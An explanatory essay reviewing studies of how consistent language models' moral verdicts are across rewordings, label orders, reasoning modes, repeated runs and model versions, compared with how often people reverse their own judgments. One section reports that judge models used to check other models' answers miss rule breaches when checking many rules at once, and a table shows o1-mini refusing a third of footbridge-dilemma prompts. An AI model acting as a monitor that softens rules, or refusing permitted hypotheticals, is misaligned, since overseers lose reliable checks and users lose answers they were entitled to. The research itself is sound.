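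The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when her account included criticism from other people. It also rose, by 1.9 points, with a sentence in which she insisted on her innocence, although the researchers had designed that sentence to lower it.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A man's girlfriend often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When he makes himself tea, she asks for an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her out of it, which upsets her and makes her feel judged. He ends his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models said no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

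The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called him "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5 called him "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the edits to this dilemma, 24 of the 26 verdict flips changed whether he was to blame.

He did the same thing in the kitchen in both versions, so his later confidence is at most weak evidence about whether he should have nudged her. It might suggest that he was pushier than he admits. It is better evidence about his character, and the forum's question is partly about character. A slightly harsher verdict is therefore defensible, but a move from no blame to sole blame is hard to justify because of one sentence.

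This kind of case was also unusually fragile, since verdicts that no one is at fault flip more often than any others. The paper gives their flip rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blame the other party.

### Changing how the prompt asks

Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions separately from the user's message, changed 22.5% on average, with 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Placement may not be the only cause, since the system-prompt version also defined the labels more briefly. Models put all the blame on one side in 71.0% of verdicts with the standard prompt, 67.2% when they explained first and 78.8% when the instructions were in the system prompt.

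The 55% figure for free-form advice needs the most caution. The models received only the dilemma, and a smaller model then sorted their replies into the five verdict categories. The smaller model agreed with one human reviewer on 48% of a test sample and with the other on 56%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 68%, so many of the apparent flips could be sorting errors. The smaller model also found no verdict in 21% of the free-form replies, and giving advice without judging does not contradict an earlier judgment.

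The sorting was much more reliable on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and the change there was large. Models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts with the standard prompt, but in only 9.2% of free-form replies, where the prompt didn't ask for a ruling.

### Whether reasoning helps

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether the layout of the prompt matters less when a model reasons through a dilemma before answering. The four reasoning models they tested still had an overall flip rate of 19.4%. The best evidence comes from two comparisons between reasoning and standard models with the same base. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three labeled protocols 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, agreement rose from 58.6% to 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini had much higher agreement than GPT-4.1 (78.4% against 58.9%), but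 the two differ in more than reasoning.

One possible explanation is that the models often chose a side early and spent much of their remaining reasoning defending it. An automated check found that in 58.3% of the reasoning texts, the model had taken a side in the first third of its analysis. Agreement across protocols was 37.9% on dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions under every protocol, compared with 76.2% where they never rechecked. But hard cases probably cause both the rechecking and the disagreement, so this doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable.

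Newer models look steadier in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, a May 2026 comparison that includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tested five models, with and without extended reasoning, on ten scenarios that were each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios.

Ten pairs are too few to show that the problem has gone away. A model that flipped on 24.3% of rewordings would still give matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs about a quarter of the time. The ten combinations of model and mode produced 6 flips in 100 comparisons, which is close to the 7.5% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for small edits on older models. The 100 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same ten pairs. The test also offered two verdicts instead of five labels, which gives a verdict fewer ways to change.

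Turning on reasoning changed the verdict on between 1% (Claude and Gemini) and 9% (Qwen3.5) of the 100 scenarios. Claude used an average of only 33 tokens of reasoning, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so Claude's 1% is little evidence of what long reasoning would do. None of the five models matched on more pairs with reasoning than without it, and Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten matching pairs to nine.

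Reasoning seemed to help more with another kind of rewording, which changed only a person's race, nationality, age or similar trait. DeepSeek's verdicts differed within three of ten such sets without reasoning and within one with it. For GPT-5.5, the count fell from two to one. These numbers are also tiny, and some of the traits the study varied, such as criminal history, could sometimes matter morally.

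*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the instructions had little effect on what models do. The models played repeated games where the ethical choice costs money, such as respecting users' privacy when a competitor might not. Across three paraphrases of the instructions, the average rate of ethical choices by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points. But this check covered just two setups, and an average can stay the same while individual choices flip in both directions.

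### Labels, order and the word "no"

The clearest evidence that models respond to arbitrary details comes from changes to the answer options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. They presented each dilemma in 16 formats that varied the names and order of the options, the punctuation and small details of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this test, changed its answer in 19.8% of dilemmas when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2". Swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" while leaving the scenarios in place changed 36.7% of its answers. The model gave the same answer in all 16 formats in only 12.6% of dilemmas.

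Some of the changes in answers are random, because the temperature was 0.6, and the comparison doesn't show how often answers changed when the original prompt was repeated. But a trivial change in how the prompt separated its sections altered 10.9% of Llama's answers, which suggests that randomness alone changes roughly that share at most. Swapping the labels had an effect more than three times as large.

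Mistral 7B seems to have answered largely by position. Swapping the scenarios changed 78% of its choices, but swapping only their labels changed about 10%. Oh and Demberg describe this as a preference for a label, but a model that followed a label would have changed its choice in both tests.

A habit of answering "Case 1" can look like a moral value. Oh and Demberg were checking an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which had reported that models prefer to save more lives, among other preferences. In scenarios generated with his code, "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time when group size was at stake, so a model that always chose it would seem to prefer saving more people even if group size had no effect on its answers. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving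 more people and about saving people over pets, so its answers did reflect the content to some extent.

The models also did well in every format when the choice was between killing a group of people and sparing them. This suggests that they understood the task and that the format mattered mainly when the choice was hard. But these models are old, and all except the Llama 70B model and OpenAI's GPT models are small. The share of dilemmas that got the same answer in all 16 formats rose from 0% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 12.6% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the figures probably overstate the problem for today's leading systems.

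The wording of a yes-or-no question can also affect the verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that most of the models they tested, unlike the people in their study, leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas, whichever option "no" stood for. A model with this bias could answer "no" both when the employee asks "Should I stay silent?" and when she asks "Should I speak up?".

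They also found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, meaning a tendency to favor doing nothing even when acting would have better results. Asking the question both ways distinguishes this from a bias toward the word "no". A model with omission bias answers "no" to "Should I speak up?" and "yes" to "Should I stay silent?", which is consistent advice, while a model biased toward "no" gives that answer to both. Some moral theories would defend favoring inaction, since they treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, but none defends a preference for the word "no".

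### When the variants ask different questions

Nokhiz and colleagues found that 7 of 9 pairs of answers (78%) to supposedly equivalent prompts contradicted each other when the question was whether to lie to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) did.

Even that figure is hard to interpret, because many of the prompts are not equivalent. One version of the dementia case includes the claim that lying violates a universal duty, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Another includes the claim that telling the truth puts a rule above a vulnerable person's welfare, followed by the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first version and telling the truth in the second, so a consistent judge might well give opposite answers.

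In one version of a case about library funding, money for rural branches would do more good than money for busy city branches, while in another, an even split would reduce total library use. A judge who cares about consequences should respond to this difference in the facts.

The method also counts contradictions too easily. In one example, a model first said that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a contradiction because the logical formulas for the two statements did not match, but most readers would see two incomplete accounts of the same view.

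Each model answered each prompt once, so there is no measure of run-to-run variation to subtract from the results. The results also show no trend with model size that could be extended to larger models. Mistral, the smallest of the three at 7 billion parameters, had the fewest contradictions (4 of 36 pairs), followed by the 20-billion-parameter GPT model with 5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama with 10. The study does show that the way a question presents the moral stakes can sway small models.

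### Which changes a judge should ignore

Wording can carry information, so a good judge's verdict should sometimes change with it. A reasonable test is whether the change in wording could alter what a careful reader believes about the case or the question. Listing "not wrong" before "wrong", or replacing "Case 1" with "(A)", gives the reader no information about the employee, her colleague or the mistake, so any effect on the verdict is a fault.

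An admission that "this isn't the first time" passes the test, because it adds a fact about past behavior. A change of narrator can pass too, since people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out unflattering details. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that when a persuasive addition changes the verdict, the change may be a fair response to new information.

Even if the change from first to third person is relevant, it only justifies a change in verdict of the right size and direction. If a model discounts first-person accounts because they are self-serving, it should generally judge narrators more favorably in the third person. On balance, the verdicts that flipped in the retelling went against narrators, although the change of labels may explain that.

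Protocol changes are harder to classify. Asking for reasons first adds no evidence about the case, but it may lead the model to use more of the evidence it already has. A different verdict could then be an improvement, just as a person's considered opinion can be better than her first reaction. That would be a reason to ask for reasons first, and it would mean that some verdicts given without them are mistakes. A change of verdict when the instructions move to the system prompt can't be defended this way, because the move adds information only about where the instructions came from.

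Even when the considerations for and against the employee's silence are almost balanced, letting the order of the labels decide is worse than tossing a coin. The order pushes every user of the same app in the same direction, and whoever writes the prompt can choose that direction. A coin toss would favor neither side over many cases, and nobody could control the result.

### Why more runs do not help

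The coin comparison illustrates the difference between random spread, which is the variation among runs of one prompt, and systematic sensitivity, which is a shift in the whole verdict distribution when the prompt changes. Researchers often deal with random spread by collecting many runs and taking the majority verdict, but this does not address systematic sensitivity.

In the example with reordered labels, the model answers "wrong" in 70% of runs with one order and 40% with the other, so single runs of the two prompts conflict 54% of the time. Suppose two companies build advice apps on this model, each with its own label order, and each app takes the majority of 101 runs. One app will almost always answer "wrong", and the other will answer "not wrong" about 98% of the time. Taking the majority removes most of the random variation within each app, so each looks stable to its own users, but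 it also raises the rate at which the two apps contradict each other from 54% to about 98%.

A developer can correct for label order by running both orders equally often and pooling the results. In the example, this gives 55% "wrong" and 45% "not wrong", so the model is close to undecided. Pooling works here because the order of the labels carries no information about the case. It would be a mistake to pool a version in which the narrator admits to acting this way repeatedly with one in which she does not, because those are different cases and the pooled result would not be a verdict on either.

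## Copies, versions and models that disagree, and the people who rely on them

The two advice apps in the label-order example run on the same model but give opposite verdicts on the employee's silence almost every time. This could be one judge contradicting itself or two judges disagreeing, and the same question applies to the 70/30 split. A single judge would have to give up one of its verdicts, but two judges may each be coherent even if one of them is mistaken.

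### What counts as one judge

The judge could be the set of trained weights, the fixed numbers that training produces and every copy of a model uses. All 100 runs in the invented case use the same weights, so on this view a single judge contradicts itself, asserting 70 times that the silence is wrong and denying it 30 times. The judge can't have changed its mind, because no run changes the weights.

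Some evidence suggests that a model's weights carry a stable view. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* had ten models rate the options in moral dilemmas under 24 combinations of scale and wording, each in a separate request. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's position on a dilemma typically varied by only about 0.14 between formats. Separate requests can't influence one another, so the agreement must come from something they share. But a stable tendency is not the same as a commitment. A loaded coin that lands heads 70% of the time also has a stable tendency, and landing tails is not inconsistent with it.

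In the talk described in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues instead that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls this entity a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a prefix that leaves open whether it has a real mind. According to Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, a notice for a talk with the same title, he compares the situation to *Severance*, a television series about office workers whose memories at work and at home are separate.

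On Chalmers's view, each of the 100 runs is a separate judge that gives one verdict without seeing the others, so the split is a disagreement among 100 judges, none of which contradicts itself. A judge can change its mind only within a conversation, for instance if the model moves from "not wrong" to "wrong" after the employee adds that the mistake will cost a client money.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how Chalmers arrives at this view and disputes his last step. Different machines can handle different parts of one conversation, so the conversation could have many judges if each judge were a copy on particular hardware. The model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, is a better candidate. But some services switch between a standard and a reasoning model partway through, so Chalmers settles on the "thread", a series of running models, each taking over the conversation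 from the last. *Where is the Mind?* instead counts a new judge whenever the model changes.

The dispute affects how to describe some changes of verdict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turning on reasoning changed GPT-5.5's verdict on 6% of scenarios and the ethical framework it cited on 11%. If a service turned reasoning on mid-conversation and the verdict changed, Chalmers could say that one judge had changed its mind, while *Where is the Mind?* would imply that a new judge had replaced the first and disagreed with it.

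Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. That omission matters little here, because verdicts can conflict whether or not anyone experiences them. A more serious problem is that Chalmers's view makes consistency too easy. A model that answered every moral question by tossing a coin would never contradict itself across conversations, because each toss would belong to a new judge. These 100 judges also differ only in their random draws, whereas human judges who disagree usually differ in experience or values.

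Users may think of the judge as a character, such as the helpful assistant called Claude, who turns up in every conversation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot playing a character keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one in advance. The range narrows as the text grows. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but never picks one. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

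If the assistant is the same character in all 100 runs, the split is self-contradiction, like a character in a novel condemning lying in one chapter and defending it in the next for no reason. If each run produces a slightly different character, perhaps a frank one in 70 runs and a tactful one in 30, the split is disagreement among characters. Shanahan and colleagues' account fits the second description better. They also hold that the underlying model has no beliefs of its own, so it has none that could be inconsistent.

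But their account concerns base models, which haven't had the additional training that gives commercial chatbots their usual manner. That training may narrow the range of characters considerably, which would help explain why Claude Haiku repeated 97.5% of its answers after four weeks. The characters are also hard to tell apart. If the only evidence of a tactful character is that the run ended in "not wrong", then saying there is a second character only redescribes the split between verdicts.

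The last candidate for the judge is the deployed service, meaning the model together with the company's instructions, filters and settings. A tax office is a judge in this sense, and people call it inconsistent if two clerks give opposite rulings on the same return. By that standard, a service whose verdicts split 70/30 contradicts itself. If the company replaces the model and the split becomes 10/90, the same judge now usually gives the opposite verdict, and users can reasonably ask the company why. The two apps with different label orders count as two judges on this view, but as one if the judge is the weights.

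A service may combine several models and have no single point of view to contradict. A tax office may not have one either, but taxpayers still expect it to treat them alike. For people who rely on the answers, the service is probably the most useful thing to judge for consistency, because they usually can't tell which copy or character produced a reply. Judging the service doesn't change how often two runs conflict.

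### Other models and new versions

Switching to another company's model changes the verdict much more often than asking the same model again. On the Reddit dilemmas of van Nuenen and Sachdeva, pairs of different models agreed on 63.4% to 77.3% of cases, averaging 70.8%. Two people who used different models would get different verdicts about 29% of the time, compared with roughly 3% to 9% for two people who used the same one. Some of the agreement is due to chance, since more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.32 to 0.62.

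When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested reasoning models, agreement between models was 81.7% on dilemmas where the models rechecked their conclusions only a little and 24.6% on dilemmas where they rechecked them a lot.

Models may differ more in their priorities than in their verdicts. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a wide range of models a survey based on moral foundations theory. The models differed in which foundations they relied on, and the differences grew with capability. Yet the five leading models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* mostly reached the same verdicts. These findings are compatible, because someone who cares most about loyalty and someone who cares most about fairness can both condemn the same betrayal.

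Models from the same brand can also differ sharply. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent the short trolley and footbridge prompts 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a few months later.

| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
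| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

On the trolley problem, a GPT-4o run and an o1-mini run would give different outcomes 59% of the time. That is less than the 67% for two GPT-4o runs, because o1-mini almost always gives GPT-4o's most common answer. The models differ more clearly on the footbridge problem, where two GPT-4o runs differ 20% of the time but a GPT-4o run and an o1-mini run differ 81% of the time.

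Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that better logical ability may make models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But they tested only two models, with one prompt per dilemma, which isn't enough to establish that. Himmelreich's later runs also showed that GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers can change within a single version.

A new version of a model may change a yes-or-no answer even if it weighs the case exactly as the old one did, because versions can differ in their pull toward "yes" or "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull toward "no" of 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible. Most of this pull came from the word itself and the rest from its position on the page. Sonnet 5 had an overall pull toward "yes" of only 0.07 to 0.12.

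Users may not know that a model's version has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. OpenAI can point that name at an updated version without telling anyone. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. An unannounced update could also affect moral verdicts, though the tests didn't measure them.

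### Why copies repeat each other's mistakes

Asking a second copy of a model for a second opinion is equivalent to asking the first copy again, because both have the same weights. If training gave the model a tendency to answer "no" or a bad moral assumption, every copy has it.

A second copy of a model helps more when mistakes vary from run to run than when they recur on the same cases. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are mistaken. If it errs in 30% of runs on every case, two copies both err only 9% of the time and disagree 42% of the time, which at least warns the user. If it errs in every run on 30% of cases and never on the others, two copies both err 30% of the time and never disagree. Models seem closer to the second pattern, since each model in the Reddit study gave the same verdict in all three runs on 87% to 96% of cases. Another copy would repeat most of any mistakes in those verdicts.

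Different models can share mistakes as well. The best evidence comes from law, where a court's decision provides an outside standard. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. An OpenAI model turned each decision into a summary with new names, the relevant facts and the best arguments for both sides. Each of three models then said which party should win, 20 times per question at a temperature of 0.

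Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted even if only one answer in 20 differed, so these figures are much higher than the chance that two runs disagree. They are still surprisingly high for a temperature of 0, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, which gives rounding differences more chance to change the answer.

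A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had favored opposite parties. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how much weight they gave the competing arguments. A lawyer who read just one of these answers therefore wouldn't see that the model had also favored the other party. Human judges are not allowed to decide close cases by chance either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his job after deciding a custody dispute with a coin toss.

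GPT-4o sided with the court's majority 53.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 did so 52.9% of the time, but they agreed with each other 79.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time and both picked the losing party in about 22% of comparisons. The published rates imply that both picked the losing party in about 36%. Similar training could explain this, but so could the summaries, which may have favored one side despite the instruction to be even-handed. At least one judge sided with the losing party, so an error here only means disagreement with the majority.

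The models were unstable on mostly different questions. Each of the three gave conflicting answers across runs on the same 24 of the 500 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. Checking a second model can therefore reveal that a question is close even when the first model answers it consistently, but it offers less protection against an error that both models share. These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for their successors.

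### When a judge model checks many rules

Developers also rely on AI verdicts when they use models as judges to check whether other models' answers break the rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that these judges often report a breach when checking one rule alone but miss it when checking the full set.

In one case from Liao and colleagues, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old's sleep, and an AI answers that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules, including that one. In another case, an AI tells someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B called this a breach of the rule against encouraging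 illegal behavior when given only that rule, but described the advice as encouraging safe behavior when given the full set.

The rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. The researchers had six judge models assess 500 conversations, repeating each request five times at a temperature of 1. They reasoned that breaking any one rule means breaking the set, so the verdict on the whole set should match the most severe verdict from the separate checks. The two differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

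When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list. But they judged individual rules more leniently when considering them together. Depending on the judge, the rate of finding a breach changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and it nearly always fell.

Liao and colleagues worry that this leniency softens rules that developers intend as absolute. That is a fair concern about a rule such as preventing imminent harm, but part of the rise in the headline rates with the number of rules could come from false alarms, since each separate check adds another chance of one. If each check produced a mistaken "yes" 2% of the time, two checks would produce at least one in 4% of conversations and 57 checks would do so in 68%. Many of the largest shifts also involved rules of style, such as "Be warm", where a judge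 given the whole set of rules might reasonably overlook a small lapse. The study has no independent record of which answers broke a rule, so it can't show whether the strict or the lenient verdicts are more accurate.

Making a judge go through the rules one by one reduced the mismatch for three models and increased it for two. Training worked better for Google's Gemma 4, whose mismatch rate fell from 71% to 38%. The researchers rewarded it for making its overall verdict fit its separate ones, and they note that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Two revised sets of rules also reduced the mismatch, possibly because both stated which rules take priority. So a judge can become more consistent without anyone settling which of its original verdicts was right.

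### What conflicting advice does to readers

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Because the wordings differed, the conflict wasn't purely random variation. They kept three answers on each side and tested whether these influenced readers (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

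In the experiment, 1,851 US residents each received one answer and then a dilemma, either the trolley problem or the footbridge. Half the conditions named ChatGPT as the source, and the others credited an unnamed moral advisor. There were 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two sides, two sources and three versions of each answer. The analysis covered the 767 people who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice.

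Advice in favor of the sacrifice made readers more likely to approve of it in both dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, this advice reversed the majority verdict when it came from the moral advisor. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Eighty percent of readers said they would have reached the same judgment without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still leaned toward the advice they had read. Readers reporting their own prior views should have given similar answers whichever advice they saw.

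Krügel and colleagues left out 59% of the recruits, which probably made the effect look larger than it would be among ordinary readers, because advice that people don't take in is unlikely to sway them. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it couldn't show whether both kinds of advice influenced people or only one.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added that comparison in Japan. Of 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the man. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions, two of them about these dilemmas, after reading advice attributed to ChatGPT or an expert. Advice for or against diverting the trolley shifted verdicts, but advice about pushing the man had no detectable effect. Ikeda suggests that people hold on to judgments based on strong negative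 emotions. With about 100 people in each condition, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The results agree on the trolley problem, which divides people fairly evenly, but conflict on the footbridge problem. Few people have strong feelings about an employee who keeps quiet about a harmless mistake, so that case may be closer to the trolley problem. If so, the model's randomly sampled verdict could influence what the employee comes to believe about her own silence.

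### Asking again until the answer suits

Two employees who send the model the same prompt get opposite advice 42% of the time. When that happens, neither employee has any sign of it, and both replies may come with good arguments.

An employee who wants to hear "not wrong" can keep asking in new conversations until she gets that answer. If she asks up to three times, the probability that every reply is "wrong" is 0.7³ = 0.343, so she has a 66% chance of hearing "not wrong" at least once. If 100 employees did this, about 66 would get a verdict that the model gives only 30% of the time. Someone hoping to hear "wrong", perhaps to blame a colleague, would succeed within three attempts 97% of the time.

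These figures assume a fresh conversation each time. The method works less well when the model is less divided. If it answers "not wrong" in only 5% of runs, someone who asks three times has about a 14% chance of getting that answer at least once.

Repeated asking also makes the verdict less useful as evidence for anyone else. Suppose her manager doesn't know whether the model leans 70/30 against her or 70/30 in her favor. If she asked once, a report of "not wrong" is 2.3 times as likely in the favorable case (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If she was willing to ask up to three times to get that reply, it is only 1.5 times as likely (0.973 ÷ 0.657). She could show the manager a real reply that cleared her, and he couldn't tell how many others she had discarded.

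## How often people reverse their own moral verdicts

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested how often people change their moral verdicts by asking them to rate six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone can save several people by causing the death of one. The researchers recruited participants online, nearly all of them British. After removing those who failed an attention check, they had 288 people who had rated all six dilemmas both times.

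The ratings ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". The second session kept the same facts but gave the characters new names, which made it harder for people to recognize the stories and repeat their first answers.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis based on the same data, gives the wording of the stories. In the shark story, a man on a pier can make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward one. In the gas story, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. The others involve pushing a man off a footbridge, killing a surgical patient for organs, cutting a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard will help the rest escape, and smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it.

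| Dilemma | Ratings that changed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | 55% | 16% |
| Hostage | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 30% | 8% |
| Average | 49% | 14% |

On average, about one person in seven reversed their verdict, crossing the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, so about 25% of verdicts changed within a week if "neither" counts as a verdict. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so few can have been small shifts between 3 and 5. The correlation between the two sessions averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that people's ratings kept exactly the same pattern.

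Most people seem to reverse a verdict now and then, and the reversals did not come from a few erratic participants. Forty-six percent of participants never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, and 21% reversed on two or more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the shares would be about 40%, 40% and 20%.

### Whether people had reasons for changing

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people reversed their verdicts because a week of further thought had given them reasons to, in which case the new verdicts should last. They invited the same people back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days and analyzed data from 241 of them. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again (an odds ratio of 4.94), and the researchers concluded that the changes generally didn't persist.

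The odds ratio does not fully support that conclusion, because it only compares people who had reversed with people who hadn't. Overall, 12% of verdicts reversed between the second and third sessions. Combined with the odds ratio, this suggests that roughly one in three earlier reversals reversed again, compared with about one in eleven of the other verdicts. This is only an estimate, because the published ratio adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas, but it implies that most reversed verdicts did not change back within the week.

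Pure chance would produce a higher figure than one in three. Suppose a person's verdicts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, like a model's runs. If her first two verdicts differed, the third would be equally likely to match either one, however lopsided the distribution, so she would reverse again half the time. (Answers of "neither" would lower this a little.) The actual figure is lower, so some of the changes probably lasted because people had come to see the case differently.

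The other tests give more support to the view that reasons played a small part. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave participants questionnaires on open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking, and puzzles that reward reflection. None of the scores predicted whose ratings would change. Two predicted reversals, but very weakly and in opposite directions.

When asked directly, almost half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16.2% said that this had changed their mind about any of them. People who reported a change of mind and whose ratings had moved accounted for 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 18.8% of the reversals. Those shares are barely larger than the group's share of the sample, so people who said they had changed their minds changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. The researchers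 acknowledge that people don't reliably remember their own reasoning, but if reasons caused most of the changes, few people could report it.

Some of the changes may also be measurement error. A participant who earns a dollar for a survey may click carelessly, and she might be more consistent about a real decision. The attention checks catch only the worst carelessness.

### Other studies that asked twice

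In an earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues asked 122 adults to judge, yes or no, whether five sacrificial acts were appropriate, in two survey sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between sessions was again 0.66, which they took as a sign of high consistency.

But the matching numbers measure different things. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average across the five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of each dilemma separately. Someone who approves of diverting a trolley but not of pushing a man, and reverses both verdicts a week later, has the same average both times. Averages usually look steadier than single answers because random changes partly cancel out. A correlation of only 0.66 between averages is therefore compatible with many changes in individual verdicts.

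A study that questioned people more often, and about kidney allocation instead of trolley problems, found similar results. In ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered the same questions about which patient should get a kidney. They changed their responses to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though individuals varied widely.

Sacrificial dilemmas are designed to be hard, so ordinary moral opinions might be more stable. Rehren checked this with data from 127 people who had rated general statements, such as that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the type of statement, 10% to 15% of ratings crossed the midpoint over one year, and 13% to 20% did so over about two and a half years. Rehren concludes that the two kinds of judgment are about equally stable. But the 14% reversal rate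 for dilemmas was over one week, and people have far more occasion to learn something in a year, so their opinions on the general statements may well be more stable.

In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the footbridge dilemma, raising and lowering the number of lives at stake. Most gave the same verdict throughout, but 24.6% either switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on whether the numbers had been rising or falling. Switching at a threshold is reasonable, since saving a hundred people is a better reason to push than saving two. It is harder to defend giving different verdicts on the same number because of the order in which the numbers came. The published summary combines the two groups, so the 24.6% can't be used as a rate of inconsistency.

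### Order and wording

People also respond to morally irrelevant features of a question, and training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two runaway-boxcar cases in random order. One involved diverting the boxcar onto a side track where it would kill one person, and the other involved either pushing a hiker into its path or dropping someone there through a trapdoor.

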